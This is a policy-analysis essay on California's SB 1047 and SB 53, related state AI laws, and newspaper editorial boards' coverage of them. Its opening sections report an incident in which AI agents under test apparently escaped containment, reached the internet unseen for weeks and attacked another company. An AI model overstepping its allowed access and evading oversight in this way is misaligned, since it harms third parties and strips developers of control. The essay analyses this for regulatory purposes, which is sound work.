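The bill counted such conduct as critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the break-in caused nothing close to either. It also doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first harm on the bill's list. One could still call AI mass-casualty attacks hypothetical, as in 2024, but it is now much harder to maintain that models will stay within the limits their developers set. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna argued for a federal regulator instead.

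#### Whether SB 1047 would have stopped the break-in

Wiener believes that SB 1047 "would have covered" the incident. That is plausible, but covering the incident would not necessarily have prevented it, and some of the bill's provisions would have helped much more than others.

The bill's most contested provision, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, would not have applied when the agents escaped. It exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model, and OpenAI was training and evaluating these models at the time. The requirement to test models before release had the same exemption.

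The duties that began before training are more relevant, assuming the model chiefly responsible cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI says only that it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main public models. The bill required developers to secure models against unauthorised access and misuse, which mostly means keeping intruders out. It also required reasonable care to stop a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court might have found that this included properly isolating the model during hacking tests. If a breach of that duty had caused the break-in, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, because the penalty clause covered any harm to property, however small. That would have given OpenAI a financial reason to check its test environments in advance.

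The shutdown duty would have added little, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, once it understood that something was wrong. Its problem was that for weeks nobody with all the information was watching the runs.

Incident reporting might have helped most. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule covered critical failures of technical controls that raised the risk of critical harm. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had treated that as a reportable incident, the Attorney General would have learned of it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI, the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the earlier discovery or grasp its importance. A company that has not understood an event is unlikely to report it. The Attorney General would also have had to know what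 to do with the report.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, stresses the outside audits, which would have begun in 2026. An auditor could have asked who reviews reports of agents reaching the internet. It is uncertain whether an auditor would have finished the first yearly audit by May or June and asked that question.

The state official who testified in August said SB 53 did not require a report on the break-in, but accounts differ on why. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, and that OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In the paper's view, the main obstacle is that a model's deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk",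 which is hard to establish when an incident causes limited damage.

Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute's wording better than KQED's. The legislature could fix the law by deleting the exclusion if KQED is right, but it would also have to lower the standard of risk if Arnold and Llerena are. They add that even when an incident is reportable, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary, so it might not have revealed much about how the agents escaped.

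### Whether state law slowed developers or drove them away

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that businesses would leave California. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) argued more broadly that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety", and asked him to imagine the Space Race if state regulations had hampered California's aerospace industry. Supporters of state laws thought well-funded companies could easily afford to comply.

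SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test the prediction about that bill. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and so far the best evidence about it is what companies have said and done in public. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, on 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. It did not ask the state to remove any existing duty.

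A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer went further, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This leaves out the 2025 lobbying. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledges that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these, and attributes the change to the recent jump in what models can do.

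Anthropic also supported New York's law when Hochul signed it, and its head of external affairs said the two state laws should inspire Congress to build on them. But *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that others in the industry were less supportive, citing a political fundraising committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

OpenAI's support for stricter rules is decent evidence that SB 53 has not seriously slowed it, since a company that found the law crippling would be unlikely to ask for more. But after the break-in, OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking responsible to regulators and investors, and stricter rules may hurt its rivals more than they hurt OpenAI. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" around established firms, because smaller developers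 would have to pay for staff, monitoring and review committees. OpenAI had made nearly the same point in its 2025 letter arguing for fewer state rules. Kimura also said that the protections might still be necessary.

The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from smaller competitors is weak against SB 53, because the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument would matter if California required smaller developers to monitor models during training. An editorial board worried about start-ups should therefore focus more on the revenue threshold in each new bill than on whether OpenAI supports it.

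Measured costs are scarcer, and neither Kimura nor OpenAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports them, puts a dollar figure on compliance. OpenAI did say that better security for testing and training had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It took these steps because of the break-in and Astra's abilities, not because SB 53 required them, though the costs sound like those that opponents of regulation warned about. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safeguards, and a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that even the provision on shutting down models was "a disclosure requirement only".

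OpenAI's account is more useful as evidence about SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care during training. Opponents of that bill can now cite the leading developer's statement that serious safeguards delay research. Supporters can answer that OpenAI's research was delayed anyway, and in a worse way, since it had to quarantine a new model and postpone its largest training runs after an attack on another company. Whether preventing the attack would have caused less delay depends on how much work beforehand would have been enough, which is unknown.

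A law can also appear to cost companies little because none of them are following it. At the hearing in August, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to check partly because some records are confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests, and that the reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The California Legislature also exempted the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must, by default, send the state every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Outsiders can read a company's published safety framework but have few ways to check whether its staff follow it.

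OpenAI warned in 2024 that companies could leave, but in July 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, KQED still described it as based in San Francisco. This covers only one company over a short period, and a headquarters location doesn't show whether a developer is hiring elsewhere.

### How much state rules conflict

Industry and the White House usually measure the patchwork of state AI laws by counting bills. Bloomberg's board cited about 600 for 2024. OpenAI, in its letter, put the number moving through legislatures in 2025 at 1,000, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, counted 1,200 in 2026 and spoke of "50 states going in 50 different directions". The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank focused on marriage and family, counted enacted laws instead, in figures published by Commonplace.

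| | Count |
|---|---|
| State AI laws enacted, 2023 to 2025 | 276 |
| Of these, regulating private companies' development or use of AI | 33 |
| State AI bills proposed in 2025 | 1,136 |
| Of these, enacted | 136 |
| Of those enacted, regulating private development or use | 26 |

About one in eight enacted laws regulated what private businesses do with AI. In 2025, only about 2% of proposed bills became laws of that kind. Many of the other enacted laws fund research (one example is a grant to the University of Wyoming), set up task forces on government use, or clarify that existing laws against child pornography cover AI-generated images.

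The same figures partly support the industry. If both sets use the same definition, 26 of the 33 laws on private companies date from 2025 and only seven from the two years before, so the total is small but grew quickly. The count stops before Illinois's frontier law and Colorado's replacement of its act.

Counting laws also treats them all as equal. Colorado's original act alone imposed extensive reporting duties on the businesses it covered, while the rules in six states that bar software from making health care decisions on its own affect only insurers and similar firms. A law in California or New York can also influence products nationwide. Commonplace accepts these objections to Colorado's act but still argues that most state laws are narrow enough for companies to live with. That seems right for 2025, though a business that operates in every state needs a lawyer to find out which of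 the 33 laws apply to it.

Only three of the states have laws like SB 53, and three law firms writing about the Illinois law in the same month described the result differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws "very similar", apart from Illinois's audits. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see "an emerging patchwork".

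#### One incident, two deadlines

The difference between California's and New York's laws that critics cite most often is the deadline for reporting incidents. Under California's law, a large developer that discovers one of its models has caused an injury has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York's law allows 72 hours, which the law firm Fisher Phillips counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

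| Situation | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer recognises a reportable incident at once | Thursday 4 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| The developer needs two weeks to determine that the event qualifies | Thursday 18 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| Death or serious injury is imminent, and the developer recognises it at once | Thursday 4 March | Tuesday 2 March |

New York's deadline usually comes first, so California's extra twelve days don't help a company covered by both laws. But if California's clock starts when the company first learns of the event, as in the second row, even before it has decided whether the event counts, the longer deadline can expire first. A company that planned only around New York's 72 hours would then miss California's deadline.

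The two laws do not strictly conflict, because a developer can obey both by meeting whichever deadline comes first. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the company has to investigate only once and can put much the same facts in each report. The company's extra burden is a second filing and some legal advice. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state ordered a company to publish information that another ordered it to keep secret, but the reporting deadlines create no such contradiction.

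The industry's better evidence is about duties that only one state imposes. New York's new office will require developers to register, charge them fees and write further rules, according to Fisher Phillips, and it can add requirements without new legislation. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. A company can comply with all of these at once, but each new state law may add another. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the three laws in July but warned, without giving figures, that further additions could produce a patchwork that regulators struggle to enforce and that diverts money from safety.

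By September OpenAI was itself endorsing additional California bills on auditors and assessors. It argues that states should "converge" on common safeguards while remaining free to change them. That is reasonable, but any state that moves first creates the kind of difference between state laws that Lehane warned about in July.

Congress could remove the duplicate filings without overriding any state law. SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting rule, which need not require reports to California, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If both states agreed to accept it, a single federal rule with a 72-hour deadline and the states' definition of an incident could let a developer file one report. New York's fees and Illinois's audits would remain, and an editorial board that objects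 to those would still need an argument for preemption.

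## How closely the boards followed industry and advocate messages

By the time an editorial board wrote about SB 1047, supporters and opponents had been sending letters and op-eds for months and had already made almost every argument a board could use. An editorial that repeats a campaign's argument is therefore weak evidence that the campaign influenced the board. The board's choice of arguments, its treatment of the ones it rejected, and any other connection to a campaign are more informative.

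Dated texts from both sides allow a fair comparison with the editorials. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) set out the supporters' case on 7 August 2024 in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Two of the four signatories had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The same day, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued against the bill in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom for a veto. The Los Angeles Times also printed op-eds by Last and Lekas, apparently on 8 August. Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, supported the bill, and Lekas, a lobbyist for the Software & Information Industry Association, opposed it.

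Several well-known letters against the bill came too late to shape the Los Angeles Times editorial of 22 August. The R Street Institute and its allies wrote to Newsom on 27 August. Lekas's association, SIIA, and the Consumer Technology Association sent a joint letter on 30 August (SIIA and CTA, 2024), and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent one on 6 September. The letters are still good evidence of what opponents were arguing that summer.

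The table marks whether each board endorsed an argument, answered it or only reported that others held it. The Los Angeles Times column is based on a whole editorial, so "absent" means the board did not raise the point. The other columns are based on two replies to the Financial Times, one clause by Greenhut about the Southern California News Group, and the headline and opening of Bloomberg's editorial. A dash in those columns means "unknown".

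| Argument | Made by | Los Angeles Times, August 2024 | Financial Times, autumn 2024 | Southern California News Group, 2024 | Bloomberg, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn of severe harm | Supporters | Endorsed: "experts in the field are calling for action" | – | – | – |
| The bill asks little of developers | Supporters | Reported, in the scientists' words: "remarkably light-touch" | – | – | – |
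| Only models costing over $100 million are covered | Supporters | Absent | – | – | – |
| Congress is stuck and California has led before | Supporters | Endorsed: the state "has chosen to lead" | – | – | – |
| The harms are hypothetical, and present ones matter more | Opponents | Answered | – | Endorsed, if Greenhut's paraphrase is fair | – |
| Developers would answer for what users do | Opponents | Reported, not answered | – | – | – |
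| Safety science is too young for binding rules | Opponents | Reported only as the word "premature" | Possibly shared in part: the board wanted vague rules clarified | – | – |
| State rules would hurt a valuable industry | Opponents | Reported, not answered | – | – | Endorsed, judging by the opening |
| Companies would leave, or foreign rivals would gain | Opponents | Absent | – | – | – |
| Washington should ideally write the rules | Both | Endorsed | Endorsed | – | Endorsed |

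Most boards argued that AI rules should be federal, but this argument is the least useful for tracing influence. The scientists wrote that "in a perfect world" AI rules would be federal, and Lekas also wanted federal oversight. A board that said the same could have been following either of them or neither.

### The Los Angeles Times

The Los Angeles Times board quoted, with attribution, one sentence from the scientists' letter, the one calling SB 1047 light-touch. In the letter's preceding sentence, the scientists had noted that the bill did not hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, even after a catastrophe. In its next paragraph, the board reported opponents' complaint that the bill wrongly held developers liable for what users might do, but did not answer it. A board that was simply passing on the supporters' case would have included the scientists' point about liability,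 which came just before the sentence it quoted.

The board left out other answers that Bengio and colleagues had supplied. The scientists had mentioned the $100 million threshold and the bill's reach beyond companies based in California. They had also claimed that the rules were less restrictive than comparable ones in Europe and China, and compared self-regulation by AI companies to the relaxed oversight of Boeing. The board may have lacked room, or may have thought its readers cared more about the principle than the details.

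*California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) repeated the scientists' letter much more closely than the editorial did. The article appeared in Fortune eight days after the letter and shares an author with it. It again called the bill a "bare minimum", pointed to companies' voluntary commitments, and cited California's record on green energy and consumer privacy. A note under the article discloses that the office of Wiener, the bill's sponsor, helped to arrange it. The editorial shares only a quotation, in quotation marks, and some general lines of reasoning.

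One of those lines is that California had led before. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who signed the scientists' letter, told TIME that Newsom could make the state a "national first-mover" on AI. The board made the same general point, citing net neutrality, data privacy and online safety for children. Of these examples, only privacy had appeared in the scientists' letter.

Wiener later used two of the board's three examples. In his statement on the veto, published by the California State Senate five weeks after the editorial, he regretted that California had missed a chance to lead as it had on "data privacy and net neutrality". The timing doesn't make the board his source. Wiener wrote California's net neutrality law in 2018, so he already knew that example.

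The board may also have drawn on the paper's own op-ed pages. It reported the objection that developers would be "liable for anticipating harm that users might cause", which is close to Lekas's complaint that they would have to "anticipate and mitigate every possible way" people might misuse their models. However, opponents had been making this argument all summer. The board did not use Last's reply that attacking a power grid is already illegal, so a ban on harmful uses adds nothing, whereas testing can prevent the attack.

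The board's sharpest charge was that technology leaders welcome regulation in public and then lobby against particular bills. Neither the scientists nor Last had made that accusation, though Last mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman had gone to Congress to discuss regulation. Later letters fit the board's description rather well. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto and in the next sentence agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical". On the day of the editorial, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also urged a veto while granting that government has an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI. The board seems to have developed this argument itself, from industry habits it had watched for years.

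#### The members of Congress

The opposing message that the board answered is easier to trace from one writer to the next. Lofgren told Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill based liability on guidance nobody had yet written. The eight members also used the word "infancy" in their letter to Newsom, as quoted by Roll Call (2024). On 27 August the R Street coalition quoted the members' sentence about the difficulty of controlling what users do with a product. Greenhut then quoted the coalition in his columns.

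The board addressed only part of this message. It argued against the members' complaint of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". It mentioned that they thought the bill premature but left out their reason, which was that the tests and standards a developer would need did not exist. This was the members' most technical objection, and the one on which they could claim some expertise. A footnote in a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats names all eight members, and the group around Lofgren had worked on federal AI law, including the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

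Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, says the members' arguments "appear to echo" those of companies such as Meta and of the investor Marc Andreessen. The members may have been repeating industry's case, but the only evidence the report offers is that the arguments are similar. Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo represented parts of Silicon Valley, where they would have heard these worries from constituents as well as companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long been committed to open-source software, also opposed the bill.

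### The Southern California News Group

The only board that appears to have opposed SB 1047 is also the one with the clearest personal link to a campaign. Greenhut reported that its editorial credited some newly signed AI laws with addressing actual problems and not imaginary ones. At least four earlier or roughly simultaneous texts draw a similar contrast:

- The eight members of Congress wanted attention to deepfakes and disinformation ahead of "hypothetical" dangers.
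- The R Street coalition called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and said that misuse belonged in separate bills, several of which the legislature was already advancing.
- Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, from a technology industry group that signed the coalition letter, contrasts a "theoretical scenario" with "real-life bad actors and harms".
- Newsom's veto message praised other bills for responding to "current, rapidly evolving risks".

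Newsom's version is closest to what Greenhut describes, because it contrasts the bills he signed with the one he vetoed. But the editorial's date is unknown, and if it was published before 29 September, the board cannot have been following the veto message. The board could also have reached its position without any of these sources, since the Orange County Register, the group's largest paper, had a libertarian editorial page for decades before anyone proposed an AI bill.

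#### Whether Greenhut sat on the board

Pacific Research Institute's *People*, a staff page at a California free-market think tank, lists Greenhut as both western region director of the R Street Institute and a member of the Southern California News Group's editorial board. According to R Street Institute's *Steven Greenhut*, he writes weekly for the news group's 11 newspapers, and his R Street job includes writing op-eds and acting as a "coalition ally" to move policy in a free-market direction.

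Greenhut has been a member of the board, but it is less certain that he was one in September 2024, because the think tank's page is undated and another biography on it describes 2021 as the current year. Nothing shows who wrote the AI editorial. The page also lists the group's opinion editor, Sal Rodriguez, as a senior fellow at the Pacific Research Institute, so the board has ties to free-market think tanks beyond Greenhut's.

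Greenhut's employer, R Street, signed the coalition letter, and he disclosed this when he quoted the letter in a column published while the bill was on Newsom's desk. In his later American Spectator column, he quoted it again as the work of "prominent tech groups" and cited the News Group's editorial in support. That column identifies him as an R Street employee but does not mention that R Street signed the letter or that he had a connection to the editorial board. A reader could take the letter, the editorial and the column for three independent judgments, although Greenhut may have contributed to at least two of them.

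Greenhut's membership in both organizations does not show that a think tank wrote the editorial. According to Southern California News Group's *Newsroom Guidelines*, one or more staff members write each editorial, it represents the view of the news group's management, and the board meets regularly with government, community and business leaders. Greenhut may have drafted this one, argued for it or had nothing to do with it. He may also have joined both organizations because he already held the views they share.

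In his column before the veto, Greenhut wrote that lawmakers had removed provisions exposing AI companies to lawsuits by the Attorney General, when lawmakers had only narrowed them. If the missing editorial repeats that mistake, he probably influenced it, since two people seldom make the same unusual error independently.

### Bloomberg and the single rule book

Bloomberg's December 2025 editorial measured the patchwork of state AI rules by counting state bills, as OpenAI had done four months earlier, and objected to putting fifty statehouses in charge of AI policy.

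But the industry made more than one argument about the patchwork of state laws. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that proposals in California and New York imposed costs well beyond those states, and that start-ups suffered most because they cannot keep a product out of a single state. It based a constitutional argument on this, citing the doctrine that limits how far one state may burden commerce in others. Bloomberg's board opened instead by describing an industry that was thriving by most measures. That is a different kind of case for federal rules, and it gives opponents a reply. Sanders and Schneier pointed out that AI companies include some of the world's most valuable firms and already comply with European rules much more onerous than any state's.

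A shared slogan is weak evidence that one party took it from another. Four days after Bloomberg's board called for "a single rule book" in a headline, Trump wrote on social media that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI. People who wanted preemption were already using the phrase, so the match doesn't show that he took it from Bloomberg.

### Why a match does not show influence

An editorial may resemble a lobbyist's letter for several reasons. The board may have read the letter and been persuaded, or the board and the lobbyist may have noticed the same weakness in the bill. Both may have drawn on a third source, such as news coverage. Campaigns also study newspapers and choose arguments they expect editors to like, so the editors' opinions can shape the letter.

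Familiar phrases are especially poor evidence of borrowing. Greenhut complained that SB 1047 would have become "the de facto national standard". Brice (2024) had used nearly the same words on the day of the veto in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, a news report that took no side. Anyone who knows how large California's market is could have come up with the phrase on their own.

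Publication dates can rule out some explanations, but they rarely prove one. The R Street letter came too late to influence the Los Angeles Times board, but R Street and its allies could have spoken to the board earlier. An editorial published a week after a letter might reflect a decision the board made a month before. Stronger evidence of influence would be a record of a meeting, a passage copied without credit, or a shared factual error of the kind that could be used to test Greenhut's role.

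After its editorial on the veto, the Financial Times received complaints from the Center for AI Policy, which thought the bill needed no rework, and the Center for Data Innovation, which thought a rework would fail. The board would probably have heard from only one of them if it had adopted either side's message whole. A campaign may still have persuaded the board on a point that neither letter writer disputed.

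### Owners, lawsuits and licensing deals

A newspaper's business interests could also influence an editorial without anyone making an argument, because owners appoint the people who run opinion pages and editors can guess what an owner would dislike. American newspapers have several conflicting business interests in AI.

In February 2025, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, announced that its opinion section would write every day in defense of personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned. Searches found no Post editorial on SB 1047 or preemption, so it is unclear whether the page opposes state AI laws, as its new focus might suggest.

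It is also hard to say which position would serve Bezos. Center for AI Policy's *There's No Middle Ground for Gov. Newsom on AI Safety* (2024) lists Amazon as a sponsor of NetChoice, which fought SB 1047. But Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which supported New York's law and whose chief executive opposed the moratorium. The new policy also did not keep opposing views out of the paper entirely. Months after Bezos announced it, while Congress was considering the moratorium, The Washington Post published a signed article opposing the proposal as alarming and extraordinarily broad.

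The owner of the Los Angeles Times, biotechnology entrepreneur Patrick Soon-Shiong, overruled its editorial board in October 2024, though on another subject. He blocked its planned endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. The editorials editor, Mariel Garza, resigned, followed by board members Robert Greene and Karin Klein. This happened two months after the board's SB 1047 editorial, so it cannot explain the board's position on the bill. Soon-Shiong has shown considerable interest in AI, and in 2025 the paper began attaching AI-generated commentary to opinion articles. Yet under his ownership the board endorsed SB 1047, which most large AI companies opposed.

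The Los Angeles Times board, the only one known to have endorsed a state frontier bill, lost its editor and other members to resignations within weeks of the veto. No editorial from the board on SB 53 turned up. The resignations may help explain this, since a board with few members writes fewer editorials, whatever its views on AI.

#### Papers suing OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Eight papers controlled by the investment firm Alden Global Capital sued the two companies in April 2024 on the same grounds. If a lawsuit made a board want to punish AI companies, we would expect these papers to favor strict bills.

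The boards of the two relevant Alden papers differed on AI regulation. The New York Daily News board asked for federal regulation more than four months before its paper sued OpenAI. The Orange County Register was also a plaintiff, yet its board apparently sided with OpenAI against SB 1047 during the lawsuit. This difference is consistent with the Southern California News Group's statement that Alden leaves editorial decisions to its papers. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm, so signing it would not have helped a newspaper's copyright claim.

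#### Papers paid by AI companies

Licensing deals create the opposite incentive, since a publisher that licenses its archive to OpenAI gains if OpenAI prospers. The Financial Times signed such a deal in April 2024. Six months later its board still wanted lawmakers to rework and clarify AI safety rules, and in 2025 its Lex column backed the RAISE Act and criticized a lobby group's proposal that would have exempted OpenAI. The Post made a deal with OpenAI in April 2025, shortly before it ran the article against the moratorium.

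News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, made a larger deal with OpenAI in May 2024. No editorial on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act turned up in either paper. The Journal's attack on New York's data center pause in 2026 suits an AI company's interests, but the paper's board had opposed limits on business for generations before the deal, so the deal does little to explain the attack.

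Bloomberg's board comes closest to simply matching its owner's interests. Its parent company sells AI tools to financial firms across the country and built its own language model in 2023, so uniform rules would probably suit the company, and the board asked for them. But that model was far too small for any frontier law to cover, and a business publication might prefer uniform rules anyway.

There are too few editorials to separate these influences statistically. The known cases include a technology-minded owner whose board endorsed SB 1047, a plaintiff against OpenAI whose board apparently opposed the bill, and a licensing partner whose board wanted better rules. Predictions based on financial interest alone would have been wrong in each case. Financial interest could still affect what boards leave out, which is much harder to detect than slant in a published editorial.

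### How campaigns used the editorials

Campaigners mainly cited editorials or tried to correct them. The Los Angeles Times listed its own editorial board among the bill's backers, alongside Elon Musk and prominent researchers. Greenhut cited the News Group's editorial as agreeing with his column. Hochul responded to the Wall Street Journal's criticism by defending her data center policy to the paper's readers.

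The Center for AI Policy's letter to the Financial Times is the clearest example of the technique. It praised SB 1047, criticized the veto, and agreed with the board that federal safety rules would be better, but argued that states should act now because Congress had not. The Los Angeles Times board had made the same argument two months earlier. A campaign can benefit from such a letter without changing the board's mind, because the letter reaches the editorial's readers if the paper prints it and can go on the campaign's own website if the paper does not.

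Campaigners seem to have valued other kinds of support more than editorials, though. On 24 September, a month after the Los Angeles Times editorial, the Center for AI Policy urged Newsom to sign the bill, leading with polling of California voters and the backing of top scientists.

### Research on whether editorials persuade

Experiments suggest that opinion articles can change readers' minds. In a study published in 2018, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none, then surveyed them repeatedly. Readers moved about half a point toward the writer's position on a seven-point scale, and most of the change lasted at least a month. The effect was slightly smaller among policy professionals than among the general public. However, these were signed op-eds that the researchers made sure people saw, while an editorial on a state bill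 reaches only the people who come across it.

The best evidence on how unsigned editorials persuade readers comes from elections. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight compared voters' intentions before and after their newspapers endorsed a candidate in the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns. Endorsements helped the candidate, but mostly when they were surprising. A left-leaning paper's endorsement of the Democrat persuaded fewer people than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. By that reasoning, the liberal Los Angeles Times board was less persuasive in supporting a Democrat's bill than a business paper would have been, and a libertarian page had little influence when it opposed regulation.

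In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centered on an industry product, announcement or initiative, and about a third of the people and organizations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covered news in another country, before frontier bills existed, but it suggests that industry's way of describing AI could reach editorial boards without any lobbying, through the news coverage their writers read.

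None of these studies measured how editorials affect governors, who also consult staff, donors and lobbyists and read editorials partly as a sign of what voters will think. SB 1047 is the only known case in which an editorial board endorsed a frontier AI bill before the governor decided on it, and Newsom vetoed the bill.
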